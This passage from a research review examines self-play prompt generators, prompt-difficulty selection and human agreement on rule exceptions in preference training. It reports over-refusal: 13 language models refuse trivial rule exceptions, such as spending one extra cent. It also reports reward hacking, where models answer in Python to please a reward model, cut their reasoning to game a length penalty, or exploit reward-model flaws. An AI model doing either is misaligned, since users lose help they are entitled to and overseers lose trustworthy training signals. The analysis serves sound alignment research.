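In the second experiment, self-play with the quality score added 2.2 points, or about 18 wins. Most of these came from Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational questions that makes up a tenth of AlpacaEval. The win rate there rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or 14 more wins. Results on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries, got worse. Kuba and colleagues suggest that their generator tends to produce structured, orderly prompts, so the model may have improved mainly on questions that resemble those prompts. The experiment has no control model trained for longer on Alpaca, so some of the gain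 could come from extra training.

The 2025 abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* states that self-play can improve models more effectively than training on data. The abstract of the later conference version adds tests of maths and coding, and states only that self-play can improve a model effectively.

### How self-play goes wrong

In some of Kuba and colleagues' experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". The drift penalty on the generator didn't always prevent this, so they added the quality score.

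Prompts can also become unreasonable while staying grammatical. After 500 training steps, one published prompt asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms approach project work differently. After 1,000 steps, another asked for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, a third asked for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The model's answers to the last two began with a warning that the task might be impossible, then attempted it anyway. The submarine answer gave the water pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times. Training on such prompts may teach a model to produce a confident design when it should explain why the request can't be met.

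In another failure, with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, the answering model learned to reply to most queries in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. An adversarial generator can't correct this kind of error, because if the reward model overrates code on every subject, there is no prompt for the generator to find where replying in code earns a low score.

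Kuba and colleagues also found that higher rewards from the OpenAssistant model did not lead to better AlpacaEval results for any of the methods, including training on Alpaca. They switched to Skywork-Reward-V2, which they found very reliable. Whether self-play worked at all therefore depended on the reward model, and they needed an outside benchmark to find out which one to use.

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured how much harm two such failures can do. Their generator reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, and the answering model must search for the information. A frozen copy of the starting model uses the article to write a checklist for each task, then grades the answers against it. The generator's reward is highest when answers meet half of the checklist on average, and zero when they meet all or none.

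To limit cheating, the frozen copy rejects tasks that are unrelated to the article or too vague to research, and long answers lose part of their reward. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks after three rounds.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full system | 43.1 |
| Without the check on tasks | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |

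Without the check, the generator drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the articles but still received middling scores. Without the length penalty, the answering model shortened its reasoning to leave more room for a long visible answer, and training collapsed. All three versions had similar scores for two rounds and diverged only in the third, so someone running a short experiment could easily miss either problem.

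*SCOPE* also compares self-generated tasks with curated prompts. Kwan and colleagues trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts, using the same grader model. Average scores were higher with self-generated tasks for two of the three models (34.8 against 33.4, and 43.1 against 41.5) and slightly lower for the third (38.5 against 39.0). The curated prompts came with checklists from stronger models, so the prompts were not the only difference. As with eva, the result suggests that generated prompts can replace collected ones but offer at most a small advantage.

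A small number of human examples can also stabilize a generator. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a self-play system for reasoning questions. R-Zero has no answer key and treats the most common of several sampled answers as correct. The variety of its questions, measured by their distinct pairs of words, fell by more than 40% in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long.

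Yu and colleagues showed the generator up to five human-written questions at a time and mixed human questions into the answering model's training. The length and variety of the generated questions then stayed stable. With about 2,300 human examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1 on nine reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.7 under R-Zero. With five times as many examples, it averaged 56.7. The human examples included answers, so better prompts may not account for the whole gain. The benchmarks also measured correct reasoning, not preference.

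### G-Zero and the value of a hint

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training because so many failures come from exploiting a judge. Its generator writes a prompt with a short hint about how to answer it well. One example in the generator's instructions is a request for a resignation email to a manager, with a hint to open with thanks for specific experiences and keep the reason for leaving brief.

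The answering model first responds without the hint. G-Zero then measures how much less likely that same response becomes once the model sees the hint $h$. For a response of $T$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid x, a_{<t}) - \log\pi(a_t\mid x, h, a_{<t})\Big],$$

where $a_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. If the average log-probability per token is −0.50 without the hint and −0.56 with it, $\delta$ is 0.06, which is typical of writing tasks in the paper's data. The generator earns $\delta$, minus penalties for long hints and for prompts that resemble others in the batch.

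The answering model then responds to each prompt with and without the hint. DPO trains the model to prefer the hinted response when given only the original prompt, so it learns to write as if it had seen the hint. Huang and colleagues train only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, because they suspect that hints with the largest effects often reveal the answer.

This method's weakness is that $\delta$ measures change, not improvement. A hint to write the resignation email in verse would make the original response much less likely, and DPO would still train the model to prefer the verse. Filtering out the highest scores removes some of these cases, but nothing checks which response is better. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of G-Zero can approach the best possible model, but their proof assumes that few preference labels are wrong.

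The results on general helpfulness were mixed. After two rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.12% to 27.86%, while Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 8.94% to 8.47%. The Qwen model improved more on maths, where its accuracy on a 2025 competition exam rose from 7.19% to 12.40%. Hints may well help a model reason more carefully, but the experiment provides little evidence that they bring it closer to human preferences.

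### J-Zero and a reward model that keeps learning

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) return to using a reward model but update it during training. They argue that a fixed reward model limits how far the answering model can improve, because training stops helping once the reward model can no longer distinguish good responses from better ones. J-Zero's generator and answering model start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model, which has had no preference training. The reward model starts as an eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

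Each iteration begins by training the generator to write prompts that draw low scores. Its reward for a prompt $x$ is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; 1-\bar r(x)-\lambda\frac{|C|}{N}\Big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the responses on a scale from 0 to 1, $N$ is the number of prompts in the batch, and $|C|$ is the number in the same group of near-duplicates. Suppose a prompt has an average score of 0.3 in a batch of 16, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the prompt is unique, the generator earns 0.64. If it is one of four near-duplicates, the generator earns 0.45. A prompt in the wrong format earns less than −1.

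This reward favours impossible requests as much as Language Self-Play's does. J-Zero then draws a large pool of prompts from the trained generator, samples several responses to each, and keeps the prompts whose responses have the largest standard deviation in score. Like eva's reward gap, this tends to remove impossible requests. But the selection is relative, so if nearly all the prompts in the pool were impossible, J-Zero would still train on the highest-ranked ones. Chu and colleagues do not test how much this selection step contributes.

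The answering model then trains on the selected prompts with GRPO. Finally, the reward model trains on preference pairs built from a separate set of generated prompts. There are equal numbers of two kinds:

- **Role pairs.** The answering model and the generator both respond to the same prompt, and the answering model's response counts as better. Chu and colleagues reason that only the answering model has been learning to respond well.
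- **Decomposition pairs.** The generator splits a prompt into three to five simpler tasks, the answering model does each one, and the generator combines the results. The combined response counts as better than one the answering model wrote in a single attempt.

One published prompt asks for a one-week Paris itinerary for a family with children aged 8 and 10. The generator splits this task into choosing transport from New York, finding hotels, planning each day's activities, suggesting restaurants and laying out the schedule.

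The role pairs are meant to keep the reward model accurate on responses at the answering model's current level, and the decomposition pairs are meant to train it on responses slightly above that level. The reward model trains on both types of pair with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

### How much the updates helped

The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. The open-ended average also includes Arena-Hard and a creative-writing test. Qwen and Gemma models judged the responses.

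| System | AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended average | Average on tests with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.22 | 9.58 | 44.91 |
| R-Zero | 11.38 | 12.66 | 49.64 |
| G-Zero | 9.20 | 10.89 | 47.41 |
| J-Zero | 28.56 | 20.81 | 54.38 |

J-Zero raised the eight-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.93 to 33.53. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at the second iteration and then declined, while J-Zero was still improving at the tenth.

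The gains on tests with checkable answers are reassuring, because a model can't raise its accuracy on maths problems by appealing to a judge's taste. eva showed no such improvement. But the comparison with R-Zero and G-Zero is uneven on open-ended tasks, because J-Zero used a reward model already trained on preference data and the other two did not. Chu and colleagues do not include a fairer baseline, which would train the same Qwen model with the same reward model on ordinary prompts.

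An ablation in the J-Zero paper shows how much the starting reward model contributed. With that model fixed, the open-ended average rose from 9.58 to 16.37. Updating it raised the average to 20.81, so about 60% of J-Zero's gain on open-ended tasks did not require updating the reward model. The version with a fixed reward model kept up with the updated version for three iterations and then levelled off, as expected from Chu and colleagues' argument about a ceiling.

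Another result fits that argument less well. When Chu and colleagues used a smaller, three-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept it fixed, the open-ended average was 19.58, compared with 16.37 for the larger version. If the reward model's ability to judge limited performance, the larger version should have done better. Perhaps the smaller version's scores happen to agree more closely with those of the test judges, or perhaps results vary by several points between runs. Updating the smaller version raised the average to 22.33, so updates helped with both versions, but how much they help is uncertain.

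The choice of starting model matters even more. A base model has barely learned to act as an assistant, so much of the rise from 6.22 to 28.56 could come from learning to give complete, well-organised answers. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which already had this training, J-Zero raised the open-ended average only from 16.97 to 17.32, and accuracy on the checkable tests rose by about two points. Most developers improving an existing assistant are closer to this second case.

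The scores also depend on the test setup. In *J-Zero*, G-Zero raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 12.93 to 18.39, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured a slight fall for the same method and starting model. The two papers used different judges. J-Zero's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a difference of a few points between systems could come from the setup. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which version of each model to report, which tends to inflate results compared with a fresh test.

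### Were the preference labels right?

J-Zero labels one response in each training pair as better without anyone comparing the two. To check these labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in both orders, without seeing the label. The table shows how often Claude chose the response labelled as better, excluding ties.

| Stage of training | Role pairs | Decomposition pairs |
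|---|---|---|
| First iteration | 87.9% | 21.1% |
| Later iterations | About 66% | Roughly 70–80% |

The decomposition labels were much worse than random at first. A weak model answers the smaller tasks badly, and combining its answers adds further mistakes, so nearly four out of five pairs trained the reward model to favour the worse response. These labels matched Claude's choice less than half the time in each of the first three iterations. With equal numbers of each kind of label, only about 55% of all labels in the first iteration matched Claude's choice.

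Agreement on role pairs fell as training continued. Chu and colleagues attribute this to harder prompts, which neither the generator nor the answering model answers well. The decomposition labels became reliable around the same time. The average late in training, about 70%, is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another.

Both kinds of pair still seem to have been useful overall. The open-ended average was 20.81 with both, 18.71 without the decomposition pairs, 19.55 without the role pairs, and 16.37 with neither. Adding the decomposition pairs only from the fourth iteration might improve the results, but Chu and colleagues do not test this.

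Chu and colleagues chose their pairs so that the labels would not depend on the reward model's own scores, but the role pairs depend on them indirectly, because the answering model is trained to earn high scores from that reward model. If the answering model has learned that unnecessary headings raise its score, its responses will have more headings than the generator's, and the response with more headings will be labeled as better in every role pair. Updating the reward model on these pairs would then reinforce its error of rewarding unnecessary headings.

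Some evidence suggests that this didn't happen. Chu and colleagues tested each version of the reward model on RM-Bench, a separate set of preference pairs. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on the hardest pairs, where the better response is written more plainly than the worse one. It fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%, on pairs where the better response is written more elaborately. The reward model apparently gave less weight to style in later versions. However, RM-Bench is a fixed set, so it can't be used to detect errors that appear only in the answering model's newest responses.

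### Whose preferences the system learns

J-Zero's main source of human judgement is its initial reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Skywork-Reward-V2 describes its preference data as the product of "human-AI synergy", so even this judgement is only partly human. J-Zero first trains the answering model to satisfy the preferences in that data, including the mistaken ones.

People also shape the prompts, although the system is described as using no data. The generator's instructions call for requests that a real user might make. They list eight types of task, limit maths and logic to about one request in six, and include two sample requests. These short instructions take the place of the thousands of real queries from which OpenAI learned what InstructGPT's users wanted. The generator may never write a kind of request that the instructions leave out.

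The reward model's updates contain no new human judgement. At 64 pairs per step and eight steps per iteration, it trains on about 5,000 pairs over ten iterations, and their labels all follow from how J-Zero produced the responses. These pairs can teach the reward model to recognise a more competent answer. An itinerary that covers hotels, meals and transport is probably better than one that omits the hotels, and most people would agree.

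Many preferences are not about competence. Someone declining a wedding invitation may want two warm sentences. Splitting the task into thanking the hosts, explaining the absence, offering congratulations and proposing another meeting would produce a longer message, which J-Zero would label as better. The same problem arises with how blunt to be about a friend's poor business plan, or whether to offer advice to someone who only wants sympathy. In these cases, the generator and the answering model have no information about what people want beyond what they learned from pretraining and the original reward model. An update can only repeat the existing preference or replace it with a general preference for thoroughness.

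Kuba and colleagues accept a version of this limit for Language Self-Play, writing that its performance depends on the quality of the reward model's judgement. J-Zero loosens the limit for competence, but its results can't show whether it also drifts away from people's preferences, because language models judged every open-ended response and checked every label. Having people compare a few hundred training pairs from early and late iterations would be a cheap test for this drift. The test would be most informative on requests for advice and personal writing, where people don't always want the more thorough answer.

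## Whether the hardest prompts are worth training on

Language Self-Play and J-Zero reward their generators for prompts that lead to low scores. Two studies of existing datasets found that small models usually learned less from such prompts, or from difficult preference pairs, than from easier ones. The evidence from larger models is mixed, partly because a low score can mean different things.

### Ranking prompts by average reward

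Xiao and colleagues measured the difficulty of a prompt $x$ by its mean reward, the average score of ten sampled responses:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r(x,y_i).$$

Prompts are ranked by mean reward, with a lower reward taken to mean a harder prompt. As a check, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 200 UltraFeedback prompts from each quarter of the ranking. When its ratings were divided into four groups, the group matched the quarter for more than 85% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. This agreement doesn't show whether low-reward prompts demand more skill or are just unclear.

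Prompts that were hard for one answering model tended to be hard for another. The difficulty rankings for two models had a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Each model's hardest quarter contained about 15,000 prompts, and more than 9,000 of these were in both quarters, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. Rankings made with the same answering model but different reward models had a correlation of 0.72.

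Xiao and colleagues compared the hardest quarter of prompts with equal numbers of easier ones for three models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The figures for easier prompts are averages over three random samples.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.10% | 24.23% | 29.53% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.63% | 25.96% | 28.62% |
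| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.75% | 34.31% | 34.76% |

The hard prompts were still useful. They raised Tulu's win rate by about six points, while the easier ones raised it by 11. Llama gained about as much from either. The models are the same size, but this version of Tulu had learned only by imitation, so Llama's more extensive earlier training may explain why it gained about as much from the hard prompts as from the easier ones.

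### Attempts to make hard prompts useful

Dropping the hardest quarter from the full dataset slightly improved the win rates of Tulu and Mistral, and saved a quarter of the computing cost. Xiao and colleagues also tried three ways of getting more from the hard prompts. Training Tulu on the full dataset in random order gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.4%, and none of the three clearly improved on it:

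- **Training from easy to hard** gave 33.8%.
- **Choosing the preferred response from 20 samples instead of five** for the hard prompts gave 33.6% and 33.2% in two versions.
- **Taking the preferred response from Llama 3 70B** for the hard prompts gave 34.4% and 26.1%.

Xiao and colleagues' test is too weak to support their conclusion that poor preferred responses are not the problem. Dropping the hard prompts altogether gained so little that even a successful fix might have gained little, and Tulu's three runs on easier prompts differed by up to 2.7 points. Training on the hardest quarter alone, with better responses, would have been a clearer test. When the larger model's responses are used, DPO can also learn superficial differences in style between the two models. In the version that scored 26.1%, Tulu's answers became about a quarter longer.

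What did help was training on only the easiest 30% of prompts.

| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.37% | 38.8% | 29.24% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.48% | 34.1% | 27.88% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.89% | 40.1% | 31.43% | 23.1% |

The AlpacaEval 2 gains are probably inflated, because 30% was the share that scored best on that benchmark. The Arena-Hard gains over the full dataset are under two points. Two other reward models gave similar AlpacaEval 2 gains of about three points.

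One comparison casts doubt on the size of these effects. Tulu reached 33.5% after training on a random 30% of all the prompts, but only 29.5% in the earlier experiment, after training on a random sample that excluded the hardest prompts. The second sample was slightly smaller, but if training on hard prompts worsens results, that sample should have worked at least about as well as the first. Unless the training settings differed, Tulu's results may vary by nearly as much as the gap between training on hard prompts and training on easier ones.

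### Difficult preference pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of a whole preference pair, meaning the prompt and both responses. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and calculated each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the results. A model with no preference between the responses has a loss of 0.69, so a higher loss means the model leans towards the rejected response even after training on the other pairs.

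When Gao and colleagues trained models on pairs in order from easy to hard, performance rose and then fell. They argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the data to use grew with model size, which supports this argument: it was the easiest 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. However, larger models may be less affected by wrong labels, which would produce the same pattern.

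Wrong labels are a serious possibility, because a mislabelled pair contradicts the others and so has a high loss. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore rules out only that most of the labels were wrong.

The paper's own examples include some clear labeling mistakes. In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a passage and offers three options. The preferred response is an excited speech about passports and World Cup tickets, while the rejected one is "Yes." In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of childish chatter. A model that had learned to avoid such chatter was probably right to disagree with the label on the hard pair.

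Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They report that it raised the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percentage points over ordinary DPO. The length-controlled gains were about 7 and 12 points on two base models. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, repeated the comparison on the same two models with GPT-4.1 as the judge and found no length-controlled gain.

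| Model and study | DPO, unadjusted | Selective DPO, unadjusted | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B, repeat | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, repeat | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

In the repeat, filtering nearly doubled Llama's unadjusted win rate without improving the length-controlled one, so longer answers probably explain the gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. However, Selective DPO scored only 3.3% on Llama 3 8B Instruct after length control, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. This suggests that something went wrong in training, so the repeat isn't decisive either.

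Filtering can also remove useful skills. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised accuracy to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to correct answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of difficult pairs, many of which involve maths.

Pang and colleagues argue that hard pairs are useful but DPO is the wrong way to learn from them. DPO's loss can fall even when both responses become less likely. In the earlier wedding example, the warm reply's log-probability rose by 2 and the curt one's fell by 1. If they had instead fallen by 1 and 4, the difference between the changes would still be 3 and the loss would be the same, but the model would have become less likely to write the warm reply. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is a particular risk when the two responses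 are similar.

Pang and colleagues used DPO on most pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4% with this method, but its Arena-Hard score fell by about four points.

Researchers do not agree on which pairs to keep. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting the pairs that a trained model separates least clearly, which are the difficult ones by Gao and colleagues' measure.

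### What a low score may mean

The results may be weak because every sampled response to a hard prompt is poor. DPO then trains the model to prefer one bad answer to another, and the preference label may be little better than a guess. A stronger model would more often produce at least one good response, which fits the result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning on maths. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a method that mostly selects moderately difficult problems and often skips those the model rarely or never solves, because they provide little to learn from.

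A second possibility is that the reward model is wrong about these prompts. Since its training doesn't determine how scores compare between prompts, a low mean reward could be meaningless. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used six reward models, including the main one from Xiao and colleagues' experiments. The 30% of responses with the highest reward scores across 378 prompts had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

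They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, so that only differences between responses to the same prompt counted. This lowered the average rating of the selected responses with all six reward models, by 0.26 points for the one Xiao and colleagues mainly used. A prompt's mean reward therefore carries some information about how good people find the responses.

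However, on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Ranking prompts by mean reward probably picks out some that are really difficult and others whose subject or format the reward model happens to score low.

The third explanation is that prompts score low because they are badly written. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with about 190,000 prompts from real users, some of them nonsensical or without a clear question. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if its worst response was short or scored low, or if the reward gap was large. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining prompts gave a length-controlled win rate 9.4 points higher than training it on unfiltered prompts. According to GPT-4's analysis,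 the filter removed unclear and unsafe prompts, as well as some with wrong preference labels.

This treats a large reward gap as a warning sign, while eva favors prompts with large gaps. Eva sampled only six responses and started with a curated collection of prompts. Among raw user messages, a large gap may more often mean the model had to guess what the user wanted.

The three explanations could each be true of different prompts. Having people read a hundred prompts from the hardest quarter, along with the responses, would give a rough idea of how common each problem is.

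### Evidence from larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on quarters of a prompt set with a much larger model. Yu and colleagues did use their filter with Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 67.5 before training to 82.9 after. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from that of training.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training on low-scoring prompts helped models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The ByteDance researchers saw no improvement when they added five million new prompts to an existing million. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the answering model's response above a reference answer. The researchers read some of these responses and found that many were worse than the reference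 and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. Adding these to the original million raised the larger model's average test score from 34.0 to 35.1. With the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

The two findings may be compatible, because the scores measure different things. Shen and colleagues' reward model compared each response with a correct answer or, for tasks without one, with the best of several earlier responses. A low score therefore usually meant that a better answer existed, so it was closer to regret than to mean reward. They also trained with PPO rather than DPO.

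People evaluated the larger model in addition to the automatic tests, and their overall score for it rose from 64.4 to 67.6, a statistically significant gain. The higher-scoring version had also trained on maths and coding first, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of prompts alone.

### From selected prompts to generated ones

Xiao's and Gao's teams wanted to know which parts of an existing dataset were worth keeping, so they didn't need to generate prompts. Selecting hard and easy prompts from the same collection also made the comparison cleaner, because generated prompts may differ from ordinary ones in subject and style as well as difficulty.

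The results apply most directly to generators that seek low rewards on general requests. They may understate the problem there, because a generator can keep producing impossible or garbled requests, while an ordinary collection contains a limited number. Favouring low reward was also no better than random choice in eva, and in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, keeping only the questions that fooled a model reduced accuracy on other questions. A generator does have the advantage that it can adapt as the model improves, whereas Xiao and colleagues ranked their prompts once, before training.

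Filtering also works on generated prompts. Yu and colleagues had a model write new prompts based on their filtered ones, then applied the filter again. Training on these prompts gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 60.2%, compared with 57.8% for the filtered human prompts, though its Arena-Hard score was a point lower. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) reports that a single reward threshold for all generated prompts changed the mix of topics, because typical scores differ by topic. The method therefore compares prompts within small groups generated from the same examples.

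The results are much weaker evidence about safety training, where the model can always refuse. A filter that drops low-scoring prompts could remove the attacks the model still needs to learn to refuse, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard would probably not show the loss.

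## Whether agreement with people holds in new scenarios

A model's agreement with people can look high overall even if the model gets every close comparison backwards. In the invented example below, people and a model decide whether to grant requests that break a company's rules. One company is a shop that accepts returns only in original condition, but the shirts in the example arrived damaged. Another is a pizza chain that delivers only within ten miles.

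| Request | Share of people who would grant it | How often the model grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a shirt that arrived ripped in half | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Refund a shirt that arrived slightly torn | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles away | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deliver a pizza 25 miles away | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both columns average 0.5. If $h_i$ is the people's rate for request $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's, the correlation is

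$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-0.5)(m_i-0.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-0.5)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-0.5)^2}}=\frac{0.48}{0.50}=0.96.$$

Yet within each pair of similar requests, the correlation is −1. The model is more willing to refund the less damaged shirt and to drive to the more distant house. The overall figure is high only because people and the model both treat the shirts very differently from the pizzas.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating the correlation separately within each scenario. Two cases can only give a correlation of 1 or −1, so each scenario needs several graded cases. The average distance between the two sets of rates matters too, because a model that was 0.3 less willing than people to grant every request would still have a perfect correlation. Distance alone isn't enough, because it is only 0.1 in the example despite the reversals.

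A similar problem can affect checks on judge models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's scores with people's scores on 50 conversations that tested models' behaviour under pressure. The correlation was 0.84, but the sample included 12 clear passes and 8 clear failures, which are easy to tell apart and raise the correlation. People disagreed most about the other 30, which were borderline. When Petrova and Burden sorted all the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the people agreed 70% of the time.

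The test should also use scenarios that are absent from the training prompts. A model trained on four levels of shirt damage may do well on two more by learning how much damage to a shirt changes people's judgment. Its decisions about pizza deliveries are better evidence of whether it has learned something general. New scenarios are especially important for generated adversarial prompts, because a generator often writes many variations on one successful idea, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training set and the test.

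Little direct evidence shows whether adversarial training passes such a test. Of the training studies below, only *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used prompts aimed at a known weakness, and it measured the results with automated tests. The other studies show how far the effects of ordinary training carry over to new scenarios, and how easily a test can overstate this.

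### Teaching models when to make exceptions

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) measured agreement with people on graded cases like those in the example. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and six degrees of violation. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. Others involve late essays, food stamps, bank loans and running a red light to help someone who has collapsed.

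The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States. Each person saw every scenario once, at a random level, then answered yes or no and explained why, which gave about 50 answers for each level of a scenario. At $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy the flour. Most people (59.6%) would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles beyond the limit, but only 9.4% would go 15 miles beyond it.

The 13 language models in the study refused most exceptions, however small. Asking them to reason with an ethical theory made little difference. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still refused to spend the extra cent, on the grounds that the friend might be upset.

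DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to imitate people's answers, training a separate copy on each scenario. They trained some copies only on yes-or-no decisions and others on decisions with explanations. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

| Training | Tested on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
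| None | All scenarios | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Decisions only | Same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with explanations | Same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Decisions with explanations | New scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o a lot, even though it trained on only 50 of them per scenario, compared with 303 bare decisions. For Gemini, bare decisions worked slightly better. OpenAI's platform rejected many training sets, so the GPT-4o results come from four or five training scenarios, while Gemini's come from all ten. The new-scenario results cover only models trained on explanations, so they don't show whether explanations help a model generalise.

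Training on one scenario brought both models closer to people on the others. Surprisingly, Gemini was closer to people on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. Averaging the refusal rates of different copies of the model might explain this. If one copy refuses 20% of the time, another refuses 80%, and people refuse 50%, each copy is 30 points away from people. But if the researchers average the copies' rates before comparing them with people's, the distance is zero. DiSorbo and colleagues averaged rates this way for a later test, but it is unclear whether they did so here.

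A simpler explanation is also possible. Both models started out refusing almost everything, so refusing less often in every case would have brought their refusal rates closer to people's. Suppose people refuse 10%, 26%, 42%, 58%, 74% and 90% of the time at the six levels. A model that always refuses differs from people by 50 percentage points on average. A model that refuses half the time at every level differs by only 24 points, even though it refuses small violations as often as large ones.

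To rule this out, DiSorbo and colleagues used a permutation test. They calculated the average distance with the levels matched correctly, then repeated the calculation for all 720 orders of the six levels. For example, they might compare the model's refusals at the first level with people's at the third. If a model refuses equally often at every level, shuffling the levels doesn't change the distance. For both groups of fine-tuned models, no shuffled order gave a smaller distance than the correct one, so the models had learned something about which violations people consider worse.

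The test doesn't show how much the models had learned. In the example with six levels, a model could pass even if its refusal rate rose only from 45% for the mildest violation to 55% for the most serious. Reporting the slope of the model's rates against people's would help with this. The test also pools the ten scenarios, so it could miss one in which the model had the order backwards. A separate correlation for each scenario would help detect that.

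Matching how often people grant a request is also different from agreeing with them on a single decision. If 60% of people would grant a request, a model that grants it 60% of the time matches their rate but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time, while a model that always grants it agrees 60% of the time. With the randomness in their answers turned off, the fine-tuned models generally gave the same decision every time.

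DiSorbo and colleagues suspected that models would be too strict, but they didn't choose scenarios by checking which ones a model got wrong, so none of these scenarios were adversarial in the sense used here. Their results show that a few hundred human decisions about one situation can improve a model's decisions in others, but not whether choosing situations the model gets wrong would work better. The same human data could support a small test of this. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the scenarios where its decisions differed most from people's and another on the scenarios where they differed least, then test both on the rest.

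### Preference tuning in a new domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested several training methods on a change of subject. They started with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B and used three tasks:

- **Summaries.** The models trained on Reddit posts and the test used news articles.
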